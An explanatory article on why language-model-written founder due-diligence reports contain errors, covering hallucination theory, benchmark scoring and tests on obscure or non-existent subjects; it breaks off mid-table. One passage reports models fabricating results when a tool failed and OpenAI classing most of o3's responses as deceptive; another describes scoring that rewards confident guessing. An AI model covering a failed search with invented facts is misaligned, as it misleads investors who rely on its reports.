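# The reliability of due-diligence reports on startup founders written by language models

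## What a founder report has to establish, and three ways it goes wrong

A founder report assesses a startup's founders and their company for an investor who is deciding whether to put money in. Venture capital firms have long written these reports themselves, but a growing number now give part of the work to a language model. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 people at venture firms that use AI heavily. Interviewees described models that draft sections of investment memos, and tools that combine CVs, LinkedIn profiles and websites into a single founder profile, sometimes with a point score. These firms are early adopters and may not resemble the rest of the industry. At almost all of them, people still make the final decision, so a model's mistake does harm when a reader believes it.

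### What investors want to know about founders

Due diligence is an investor's investigation of a company before a deal. Its two goals, according to *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital* (Fu and Taylor, 2024), are to assess the startup's potential and to verify its claims. Verification deals with questions of fact, such as whether a founder once ran a payments department, which anyone who worked there can answer. Assessing potential requires judgements that no document can settle, such as whether she will stay calm when her first large customer leaves.

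*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of what investors look for, based on a survey of 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms. When asked what matters in a management team, more than two-thirds named ability. Industry experience came next, followed by passion, experience of starting companies, and teamwork. Of these, only the two kinds of experience leave much of a written record. *Due Diligence Dilemma* (Aran and Packin, 2025) explains that early investors also want to know who owns the shares, what binds the founders to the company, and whether the company owns its patents and code. The answers are usually in private contracts, which a model can read only if somebody uploads them.

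Investors give the team so much weight because a very young company offers little else to examine. At the earliest stage, investors told Hellmann and colleagues, a company is little more than some founders with an idea. It has hardly any revenue to analyse, and forecasts are poor. Early-stage investors surveyed by Gompers and colleagues reported that only 26% of their companies met their projections, and nearly a third of these investors did not forecast cash flows at all. In the same survey, 53% of early-stage firms ranked the team as the most important factor in choosing an investment, against 39% of late-stage firms, which have more of a business to look at. *Practices of European and American venture capitalists* (Le Pendeven, Verbouw and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar survey of 611 venture capitalists in continental Europe in 2022, in which 55% ranked the team first.

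Investors also favor information about founders when nobody asks them to explain their choices. *Shai Bernstein* (Zimmerman, 2015) describes an experiment that Bernstein, then at Stanford's business school, ran with two colleagues on AngelList, a website that matches startups with investors. Nearly 5,000 investors received emails about real startups. The researchers randomly varied whether each email described the founding team, the company's progress in the market or its existing investors, and recorded who clicked to learn more. Information about the team had the largest effect, and it was the only kind that experienced, successful investors responded to. A strong team may be a sign of a good idea, since able people have other options. But investors who knew the field and could judge the idea themselves responded just as strongly, so Bernstein thought the team's ability to carry out the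 plan also mattered in its own right.

Investors may give founders too much weight. *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) examines the files of one early-stage fund in Chicago, which had scored 366 companies on team, market, product and prospects for a later sale or funding round. Companies with high team scores were more likely to raise at least $1 million afterwards, but the team score did not predict whether a company raised more than $10 million or survived. The market and product scores were better predictors of those two outcomes. The results come from a single fund, and Jang and Kaplan call them noisy. Still, a founder report can be accurate and be less useful for predicting a company's success than its reader supposes.

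### How much checking people do

The average firm surveyed by Gompers and colleagues took 83 days to close a deal. In that time it spent 118 hours on due diligence and called ten references, people who had worked with the founder. Early-stage firms spent 81 hours and called eight references, while late-stage firms spent 184 hours and called thirteen. Aran and Packin quote advice to also call people the founder did not list, since they "can tell you a lot".

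These are investors' own estimates from 2015 and 2016, and investors have some reason to overstate their effort. Fu and Taylor used location signals from mobile phones near the offices of investors and startups to estimate how long the two sides met in person before roughly 22,000 American deals between 2018 and 2023. Where they detected any meeting, the average was 32 hours, and the median was much lower. The method misses video calls, phone calls and desk research, so the figure does not contradict the 118 hours. The estimates are more useful for comparing deals. Meeting time fell by 22% when the number of recent deals per investment professional doubled, and it also fell in hot markets.

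Aran and Packin argue that the practice in the survey looks out of date. They say that in the 2020s, firms racing for deals made fewer reference calls or none, and increasingly skipped background checks. Much of their evidence comes from the boom around 2021. *VCs Are Spending More Time on Diligence Not Less* (Walker, 2025) reports that funds have since slowed their spending. Despite its title, the article measures how fast funds invest their money, not how many hours they spend checking. Eighty-one hours and eight calls remain the best available benchmark for an early-stage deal, though a busy investor in a busy year does less.

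Most startups never get that much attention. For each investment it makes, the average firm in the survey considers about 100 companies, meets the managers of 28, discusses ten among the partners and starts formal due diligence on about five. Le Pendeven and colleagues found that European investors meet 17 management teams per deal. A model can write a report on all 100 companies, so it is often fairer to compare its report with a quick look at the pitch deck, the slides founders use to ask for money, than with two weeks of human work. The danger is that a polished report on the 60th company looks just like the product of those two weeks.

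### Two ways a model writes the report

In the simplest arrangement, the investor gives a model the pitch deck, which the founder wrote to raise money, or just the founder's name, and asks for an assessment. The model can draw only on that material and on what it learned about the people and the company in training. The reader can check a statement against the deck but has no document to check for anything the model recalled from training.

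The other arrangement adds web search. Software fetches pages and gives their text to the model, which writes from them and cites them. A stricter rule, source grounding, requires each statement to be supported by a retrieved document that the reader can open. Some products use a research agent, a language model that searches the web over many steps, choosing what to look for as it goes, and then writes a cited report. Tech.eu's *Inside Startup Due Dil* (2026) describes one such product, which has nine specialist agents for matters such as founders, market and ownership, and a tenth that sends weak work back to be redone. It produces a first report in about ten minutes. The product's maker, the investor Vlad Tislenko, concedes that it may make mistakes and still recommends talking to people who have worked with the founder.

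Searches can also follow a fixed plan. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system at a British fund that extracts the founders' names and roles from the deck and then runs at most ten web queries. Each of up to three founders gets one query, plus a second if the deck gives their role. The remaining queries cover the company and its market. The software fetches the top two pages for each query and keeps the first 4,000 characters of each. It then adds the entry from Companies House, the British company register, and numbers every source before the model starts writing. For this first screening, the system stores each source's title and address but not its full text, so an auditor can see which sources the model was given but not the passages it read. The plan yields at most four web pages for any one founder, and some founders have fewer than four pages about them.

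A model that uses search can still fill gaps from memory. If the fetched pages leave out the year of a degree, the model can supply one, and that year will appear in the same paragraph as the properly cited facts.

### A sample passage

The following passage is invented, as are the founder and her company. It imitates the style of a model-written report.

> Maria Keller completed a master's degree in computer science in 2014, then spent five years as head of payments at a bank. Her app now reaches 1.2 million users. She is an exceptionally strong founder because she has deep domain expertise and a proven ability to execute. Founder score: 8.7 out of 10.

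Nothing in it looks wrong. Each failure below concerns what stands behind the words, and the words alone give no clue to that.

An invented specific is a precise detail, such as a degree, date or number, that the model produced without a source. Suppose that Keller's deck mentions a master's degree without a year, and no page on the web gives the year either. If the model then writes 2014, that year is an invented specific even if it happens to be correct, because the model had no source for it. The reader can't tell whether such a guess is right. The model should have abstained, which means answering that it found no graduation year.

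An unverifiable claim is one that the available evidence neither confirms nor contradicts. The figure of 1.2 million users is a typical example. Suppose the number appears in the deck, so the model did not make it up. Only the company holds the data, and "reaches" could cover everyone who ever downloaded the app, everyone who opened it last month, or every customer of a partner bank who could download it. The claim may be true, but corroborating it requires a source that does more than repeat what the founder said. A news article that took the number from her press release does not qualify, and a famous investor's backing is weak support because that investor may have relied on someone else's checks.

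Such a claim is also hard to refute, because that takes directly contradictory evidence about the same person or company, the same period and the same measure. A filing that showed 140,000 monthly active users in March would refute a claim of 1.2 million monthly active users that month, but not a claim of 1.2 million downloads. A failure to find any evidence would not refute either claim. In the system that Tang and Carson describe, the model labels the support for a topic as external, registry, deck only or none, which keeps some of these differences visible. However, each label covers a whole topic, such as the company's progress with customers, so one number inside a well-supported topic can still rest on the founder's word.

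Keller's 8.7 is a rating without quantitative grounding. The report gives it to one decimal place without stating any criteria, weights or comparison group of founders. Human investors score founders too. At the fund that Jang and Kaplan studied, analysts built the team score from separate marks for such things as the number of founders, their business and engineering experience, their time in the industry, their passion and the quality of their advisers. They added up the marks and capped the total at ten. The method is crude, and passion is hard to mark, but a colleague could dispute an individual mark, which nobody can do with Keller's score. The result also depends heavily on which criteria a firm chooses. Some firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed award points for seniority, earlier company sales and well-regarded backers, while others deliberately play down education, so the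 same founder can score well at one firm and badly at another.

Even a score calculated by a clear method has to be checked against outcomes. The base rate is the share of all comparable startups that succeed, and precision is the share of a method's picks that succeed. Roughly 10% of the companies that came to the Chicago fund's attention later raised at least $10 million (the base rate), compared with 32% of the companies it invested in (the precision). Some of the difference may come from the fund's money and introductions, though Jang and Kaplan think selection is the more likely cause. If founders who score 8.7 succeeded only at the base rate, the score would not help an investor choose startups.

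One failure can also cause another. Keller's score of 8.7 presumably depends partly on her years at the bank and her user count. If those are wrong, the score is wrong too, and a reader who skips to it won't see why.

### Where a false statement comes from

Suppose Keller was never head of payments anywhere. The sentence claiming he was could have got into the report in three ways, and it would read the same in each case.

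The model may have invented the job, in which case neither the deck nor any web page mentions a bank. A reader who asks for the source will discover this immediately.

Keller may also have made the claim herself, in the deck or on LinkedIn, and the model repeated it. Source grounding doesn't protect against a founder who lies, because the sentence matches its source perfectly. Only a record or a person independent of her will help. Founders also know that software may read their material first. Investors told Hellmann and colleagues that some founders adjust their websites and profiles to suit the keywords they expect an AI system to favour. Even when they don't lie, these founders have shaped much of the material from which the model writes.

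The remaining possibility is that a different Maria Keller ran payments at that bank for five years. The job is real, the link works and the cited page supports the sentence word for word, but the report has the wrong person. This is an error in identity matching, which means deciding whether two records with similar names concern the same person or company. A reader who clicks the link will be reassured unless something else on the page, such as a photograph or a home town, reveals the mix-up.

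An investor who treats all three problems as "hallucinations", the usual word for a model's false statements, will tend to choose the wrong remedy. Better citations address the first problem but do little about the other two.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can explain why a system trained to predict text would fill a gap about a little-known person instead of leaving it open, but it cannot give the error rate of a particular product. To measure that, researchers run controlled tests. They ask questions whose answers they already know, or questions about people who do not exist, and count how often the system invents an answer and how often it declines to give one. These questions are usually short, so audits of finished reports are closer to what an investor reads. In an audit, researchers check whether each cited source supports the sentence that cites it, but they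 will miss a founder's lie if the source repeats it.

Accurate facts don't guarantee a useful founder score. Prediction experiments test scores by comparing them with what later happened to the companies. They have to guard against hindsight, because the outcome may be in the model's training data or the model may find it on the web. A field study at a working fund adds real pitch decks and analysts, but its results depend on that one fund's portfolio. Recorded cases, such as lawsuits and exposed frauds, prove that a given failure can happen and sometimes show what it cost. They are almost no help in estimating how often it happens, because false statements in founder reports go unrecorded when nobody checks them.

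## Theory: why a language model fills gaps about little-known people

Developers build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. During post-training, developers adjust the resulting base model so that it follows instructions and makes fewer mistakes. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), argued that each stage leads a model to fill gaps with guesses, for a different reason. The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* and added an experiment.

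One example in the preprint involves the kind of detail a founder report might include. The researchers asked three popular models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. The models gave three different titles and placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. Kalai finished at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, so only one model named the right university, and all three titles and years were wrong.

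### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false statements. Real text contains plenty, and models repeat them, but the researchers wanted to know whether models would make errors even without false statements to copy. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. A base model gives every statement some probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to E.

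They then imagine a test of judgement. A fair coin decides whether the judge sees a true statement from the training distribution or a false one picked at random from E, and the judge has to tell which it is. Any language model can act as the judge. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem links the two tasks:

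error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the judge's two possible mistakes separately. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement appears in the test with a probability of 1/(2|E|), so accepting one adds at least twice as much to the writing errors as to the judging errors.

Rejecting a true statement has a less direct effect. The judge rejects any statement to which the model assigns a probability of at most 1/|E|. But a well-calibrated model still writes these improbable statements, taken together, about as often as they occur in the training text. At most |V| of them are true, so the model writes a true one with a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the improbable statements it writes must be false.

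The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration as the gap between how often its own output lands above the 1/|E| line and how often real text does. A weather forecaster passes a similar check if her average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rains. Pretraining tends to keep δ small because, if there were a gap, scaling the probabilities above the line up or down would make the model better at predicting text, which is what pretraining optimizes for.

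Suppose a model has never seen Maria Keller's birthday and has to name a day. There are 364 wrong answers and one right one, and the judge can only guess whether a given date is right, so it errs half the time. Doubling that error rate and subtracting 1/364 gives an error rate of at least 99.7% for a calibrated model. A model that picks a day at random is wrong 364 times in 365, also 99.7%, so the bound is almost exact here. Models rarely misspell a word even when they invent a date, because spelling follows patterns that a judge can learn.

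### Facts that appear once

A model can reliably state a person's birthday only if the training text contained it. To estimate how many such facts the text left out, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she recorded only once. The method gives a 20 in 100 chance that the next bird belongs to a new species. The equivalent for training text is the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N.

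The proof appears in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It assumes that each correct answer is drawn at random from a list of possible answers, independently of all the others. An answer that never appeared in training had no influence on the model, so one can imagine drawing it after training has finished. The judge's verdicts on that question are then wrong half the time on average, whatever they are. Doubling the half gives a writing error rate about equal to the unseen share, which the singleton rate estimates. With a probability of at least 99%,

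error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and "I don't know". The term with N is there because the singleton rate in a finite sample can differ by chance from the true unseen share.

In the article's example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. That figure leaves out the theorem's corrections. With 100 million training examples, they subtract about half a percentage point for the number of possible wrong answers and one and a half for chance, which lowers the bound to 18% minus δ. With only one million examples, the correction for chance alone is almost 12 points. The theorem also shows that, with 100 million examples, it is possible to build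 a calibrated model that errs on no more than about 20.1% of questions, so the singleton rate is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

The 20% is an average over all questions, including those about famous people. The supplement's upper bound uses a model that memorises every fact it has seen, even once. All its errors are on facts it has never seen, and when it answers questions about those, it is nearly always wrong. An investor asking about an obscure founder may therefore face an error rate far above the average.

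A first-time founder's degree and job dates resemble the facts in the theorem. Nothing in Keller's name implies that she graduated in 2014, and the year may appear on one profile page or nowhere. Kalai and colleagues give obituaries and town meeting notes as typical places for facts that appear only once, whereas models seldom err on Einstein's birthday. The fit is imperfect because Keller's career gives some clues to the year, so the answer isn't fully random. These clues make a model more likely to guess correctly, but its wrong guesses are also harder to notice.

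The bound is also weaker when a question has few possible answers. If every question were about a graduation year with 20 plausible values, the correction for wrong answers would grow to more than ten points, and the guaranteed error rate in the example would drop from 18% to about 8%. A random guess among 20 years would still be wrong 95% of the time.

A model can also get a fact wrong when the fact appears many times in its training data. Books and articles are mentioned on home pages, on CVs and in other people's reference lists, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse at storing titles than a database. A model could likewise get a founder's degree wrong even if the degree appears on five web pages. Kalai and colleagues also report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely corroborate the main result, the link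 between singletons, calibration and false statements.

### How confident errors develop in training

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied what happens inside a model as it learns about people by training small models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and city. One of them, James Frida Zhu, had studied statistics in Rotterdam, worked for a company called Global Dynamics and lived in Cairo. The researchers wrote each fact in many different ways and tested the models on wordings they had not seen for that person, so a model could not pass by reciting a sentence.

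The models learned in three phases. They first learned which universities and employers were common overall, without connecting any of them to a person. Progress then stalled, with accuracy about individuals near zero. The length of the stall was almost proportional to the number of people in the data, perhaps because a model must train on several mentions of the same person before it can link the facts to that person. After the stall, the models began to recall who had studied where.

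During the stall, a model seems to be learning to use a person's name when it predicts their employer. Attention patterns determine which earlier words feed into each prediction. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the stall, the new model didn't stall. Repeating some people more often than others also shortened the stall, but it slowed learning about the people who were rarely mentioned. If real training text has the same effect, models will be slower to learn about little-known founders.

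The model began making confident errors about people absent from its training data at the same time as it learned facts about the people in it. Before that, when asked about someone new, it assigned probabilities to employers according to how common each one was, which is the best possible guess without other information. Afterwards, it favoured particular wrong employers with more confidence than the evidence justified. It was still less confident than it was about people it had seen, so its confidence provided some signal that a system could use to decide when to abstain.

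The models had about 44 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and no post-training. Every biography also contained all six attributes, so the training data had no examples of a missing fact or of someone declining to answer. The study explains how the tendency to fill gaps can arise in pretraining, but an investor cannot infer from it how strong that tendency is in a commercial product.

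Training an existing model further on new people may not be a good remedy. When Zucchet and colleagues tried this, recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in some of the old biographies helped only partly. An investor who wants a model to cover this year's founders is probably better off giving it documents about them to read.

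### Why later training leaves guessing in place

Post-training could remove these errors, because it doesn't have to preserve calibration. Developers can reward a model for answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this, because the tests the field uses to compare models give no credit for that answer.

Most of these tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing invented facts might earn 5 or 6.

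The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the effect. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was slightly higher, at 21.8% against 20.2%.

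This is good evidence that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but weaker evidence that scoring is why today's models guess. To show that scoring is the cause, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare them, which Kalai and colleagues did not do.

### What a wrong answer should cost

The remedy they propose is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. Choose a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, its expected score from answering is

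c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive, and answering is worthwhile, only when c is greater than the threshold t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The preprint gives 2, which is an error.) If a model is 80% sure of Keller's graduation year, giving it has an expected score of 0.2 points. At 60%, the expected score is −0.6, so the model should leave the year out. With t = 0 there is no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. Ordinary accuracy tests work this way.

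An investor could choose t by deciding how much worse it is for a report to state a false degree than to omit a real one. But the rule works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right, and the experiment in the *Nature* article gives reason to doubt that it can.

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put the SimpleQA questions to four frontier models of the time. In one condition, they asked each question as it stood. In the others, they added an instruction that set the threshold at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 points. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the system replies "I don't know". (At a threshold of 0, where abstaining is pointless, the model picked the better of its two answers instead.)

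| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Score with 1-point penalty, no rule stated | Score with 1-point penalty, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

*Each cell gives the result without the safeguard, then with it.*

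With a one-point penalty, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so subtracting the score from the accuracy gives the error rate. When the prompt didn't state the scoring rule, the safeguard cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14%, and its accuracy fell by seven points. Gemini's errors fell from 28% to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. When the prompt stated the rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero.

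Stating the rule without any safeguard also helped, raising GPT-5's penalised score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, models abstained more as the threshold rose, though not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a system that answered "I don't know" to everything would have beaten them. When requesting a founder report, it is therefore worth telling the model to state a fact only when it is 75% or 90% sure, but the remaining facts will be less reliable than that threshold implies.

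The safeguard misses some errors, mostly those where the model gave the same wrong answer twice. If asked again for Keller's graduation year, the model may repeat 2014. The experiment was also a demonstration on short questions, with each model at its default settings, and Kalai and colleagues caution against using it to compare the models.

### What the theory leaves open

OpenAI's preprint *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) says hallucinations are not inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain." It says errors are inevitable only for base models, and that a system could easily avoid them all by answering a fixed list of questions from a database, doing arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replying "I don't know". Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield reads the preprint more pessimistically. In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT*,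 Xing takes it to show that false statements are "mathematically inevitable".

The mathematics supports this claim. A model that always abstains is badly calibrated, because most real text is not an abstention. Its δ is therefore large, so the inequality still holds but no longer implies that the model must make errors.

Poor calibration alone does not let a model avoid falsehoods, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, in which the model produces statements without being asked a question. Under its basic assumptions, the earlier bound weakened as the training text grew and eventually guaranteed nothing, so it remained possible that enough data would solve the problem. Das and Srivastava removed that dependence on size and showed that the key quantity is "innovation", the probability that a model produces statements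 absent from its training text. A model that innovates will, with high probability, also produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone won't prevent this. The result assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Under those assumptions, a model can avoid errors only by repeating what it has read or abstaining.

Xing's other objection is economic and harder to dismiss. Xing argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that working out how certain an answer is takes more computation than guessing. The safeguard in the experiment does require more computation, since it needs two answers and a judgement where a plain reply needs one answer. But Xing is writing about consumer products. An investor about to wire half a million dollars can afford the extra computation, and if she sees a blank next to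 "graduation year", she at least knows what to ask the founder.

Search changes the problem more than anything discussed above. The singleton theorem concerns facts that a model must recall from training. If the model finds a page that gives the date Keller became a director, it can copy the date, however rare that fact was in the training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces false statements, but they point out that the scoring argument still applies whenever search finds no clear answer. That is likely to happen often with first-time founders, because there may be few web pages about them.

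The theory also does not cover founders who lie, because it assumes that the training text is true. It does not cover mix-ups between people with the same name either, because it defines errors only in relation to the question as written. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes errors that depend on what the user meant, such as an answer about mobile phones when the user meant landlines.

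Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The *Nature* experiment has since added some data, but it used general knowledge questions.

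## Controlled tests: what models say about obscure, same-named and non-existent subjects

Questions with known answers are easy to find for famous people, but few first-time founders are famous. To get around this, one researcher asked models about himself, another checked a machine-written account of her own life, and others tested models on invented things or on company records with official identification numbers. None of these tests sampled startup founders, so applying the results to founder reports requires some inference.

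### Well-known people, with and without web search

OpenAI built PersonQA to provoke false statements about people. In April 2025, the system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report published with the models, reported false-answer rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. o3 also answered more questions correctly than o1 (59% against 47%) because it attempted more of them.

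GPT-5, which replaced these models a few months later, did much better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which models write biographies of notable people. A copy of o3 then lists the factual claims in each biography, and other copies check them on the web, marking each true, false or unsure. Without browsing, OpenAI found errors in 24.2% of o3's claims, 37.7% of o4-mini's and 3.7% of those by gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. Across this test and two similar ones, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, with or without browsing.

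The same model did far worse on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% correctly and 40% wrongly, and declined about 5%. SimpleQA's questions are harder, but the format probably matters too. A model writing a biography can leave out a date it isn't sure of, while a model asked for that date directly has to answer or decline. An investor who gives the model a form with a box for every degree and job title is giving it a task closer to SimpleQA. The biographies were also of notable people, who are widely written about, so 3.7% is close to a best case for a first-time founder.

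OpenAI tested what models do when a tool fails by giving them tasks that required one, such as a web browser, and then disabling it or making it return error codes. Earlier models tended to make up the information they could not fetch. OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% of gpt-5-thinking's. A reader of the finished text would not know that a search had failed, so it is worth checking in a research agent's log whether its searches returned anything.

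Developers' headline figures for newer models should be treated with some caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. The model's hallucination rate was 4.2% in the early copies and 2% in one saved about two hours later. Over the same period, the rate given for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. Sol had been out since July, so OpenAI probably changed the measurement rather than the model. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. Astra's rate is clearly lower than Sol's in both versions, but an investor shouldn't assume that the 2% rate applies to statements in a founder report.

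### Separating errors from abstentions

A model can lower its error rate by knowing more or by declining to answer more often, and a reader can't tell which from a single percentage. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by the independent AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, makes it possible to distinguish the two. Its questions test what a model can recall about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. They are not specifically about people.

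The test's net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as with the one-point penalty in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model answered wrongly, answered partially or declined. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a hallucination rate of 25%. On SimpleQA, OpenAI would report a rate of 10% for the same answers, because it divides by all the questions.

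On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a net score of 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and declined only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, which together with its net score implies that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Gemini's results are preferable for a founder report, because leaving out a founder's degree does less harm than reporting a false one. The leading scores on that date did not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

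When the test began, in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, so their wrong answers were almost as common as their right ones. Models have probably improved since then by more than their scores have risen, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra first on the older version, with a net score of 44. A low hallucination rate is useful only if the model also answers some questions correctly. The lowest rate at that time, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined to answer almost every question it couldn't answer correctly.

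Some strong models still rarely decline to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that this model answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly and expressed uncertainty about 12.9%. That leaves about 27% wrong.

### One researcher and 33 models

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the answers himself, which the subject of a biography is best placed to do. He is a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm who is not widely known, and he knows of nobody else with his name. He sent the prompt through the developers' programming interfaces, where web search is normally off, rather than their chat apps.

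Of the 33 models in his results, 13 made no mistakes, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.1 made two mistakes, Gemini 3 Pro made four and Grok 4 made nine. The worst was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, which made at least ten mistakes and invented a whole timeline. Newer models were not always better, since the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash made no mistakes.

Many of the mistakes were in details that a founder report would include. Monperrus completed his doctorate in 2008, but three models gave the year as 2007 and others as 2009. Some put the doctorate at Lille or Bordeaux instead of Rennes. Others moved his postdoctoral job from Darmstadt to McGill or Gothenburg, named the wrong supervisor, or credited him with a European Research Council award that he never won. A reader with a general idea of his career would notice few of these mistakes, because most are close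 to the truth.

Monperrus had a sample of one, so his test shows that such errors happen and what they look like, but not how often they happen to other people. The test also does not rank the models reliably, because he gave each model the prompt only once and counted mistakes without dividing by the number of claims. The longest answer, from gpt-oss-20b, had the most mistakes, but it was eight times as long as the shortest, from GPT-5 nano, which had none. Qwen3-235B replied that no widely recognised person had this name, which Monperrus accepts as correct but which does not help anyone who wants his biography. He has also published research for many years, so the models' training data probably contained more about him than about most first-time founders.

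Monperrus then tested whether models could check biographies for false claims. He gave each model a biography and a list of all the false claims he had found in any of the answers. Gemini 3 Pro did best, catching 87.5% of the known errors, and almost 99% of the claims it flagged were errors. An investor has no such list, and this method cannot find errors that are missing from it.

### Questions about things that do not exist

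Researchers don't need an answer key when the subject doesn't exist, because anything a model states about it is made up. Jung and Gonen (2026) used this idea in *PhantomBench* to test 23 models on 62,411 non-existent terms and entities. Both are at the University of British Columbia and were not testing a model of their own.

Jung and Gonen generated 36,901 terms from real vocabulary in medicine, science and law. Their software joined parts of different words, so that "enteric" and "macromolecule" became "entermolecule". It then replaced half the words in a real term with these invented words, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". To make 25,510 entities, such as conferences, elections and battles, the software combined a common pattern with a rarer name, such as "Battle for" with "Wagner". Jung and Gonen then discarded every result that appeared in a collection of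 3.4 billion documents. A web search on a subset of the rest flagged 4.6% as existing, but removing those did not change the findings.

The researchers asked six core models about the whole collection. The models failed to express doubt 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant or referred to. A model can simply answer "no" to "Is there anything called X?", but it can answer "What does X refer to?" correctly only by rejecting the premise that X exists. Jung and Gonen also suggest that a question about meaning allows many plausible answers, whereas a question about a date or a place is more restrictive.

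The six core models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and their results varied widely. Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain in 73.3% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in only 7.3%, though Llama also declined more often when asked about real things. Jung and Gonen tested larger models on about a thousand terms and a thousand entities, but the only proprietary models among these were four of Google's Gemini models.

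| Model | Does it exist? | What does it refer to? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
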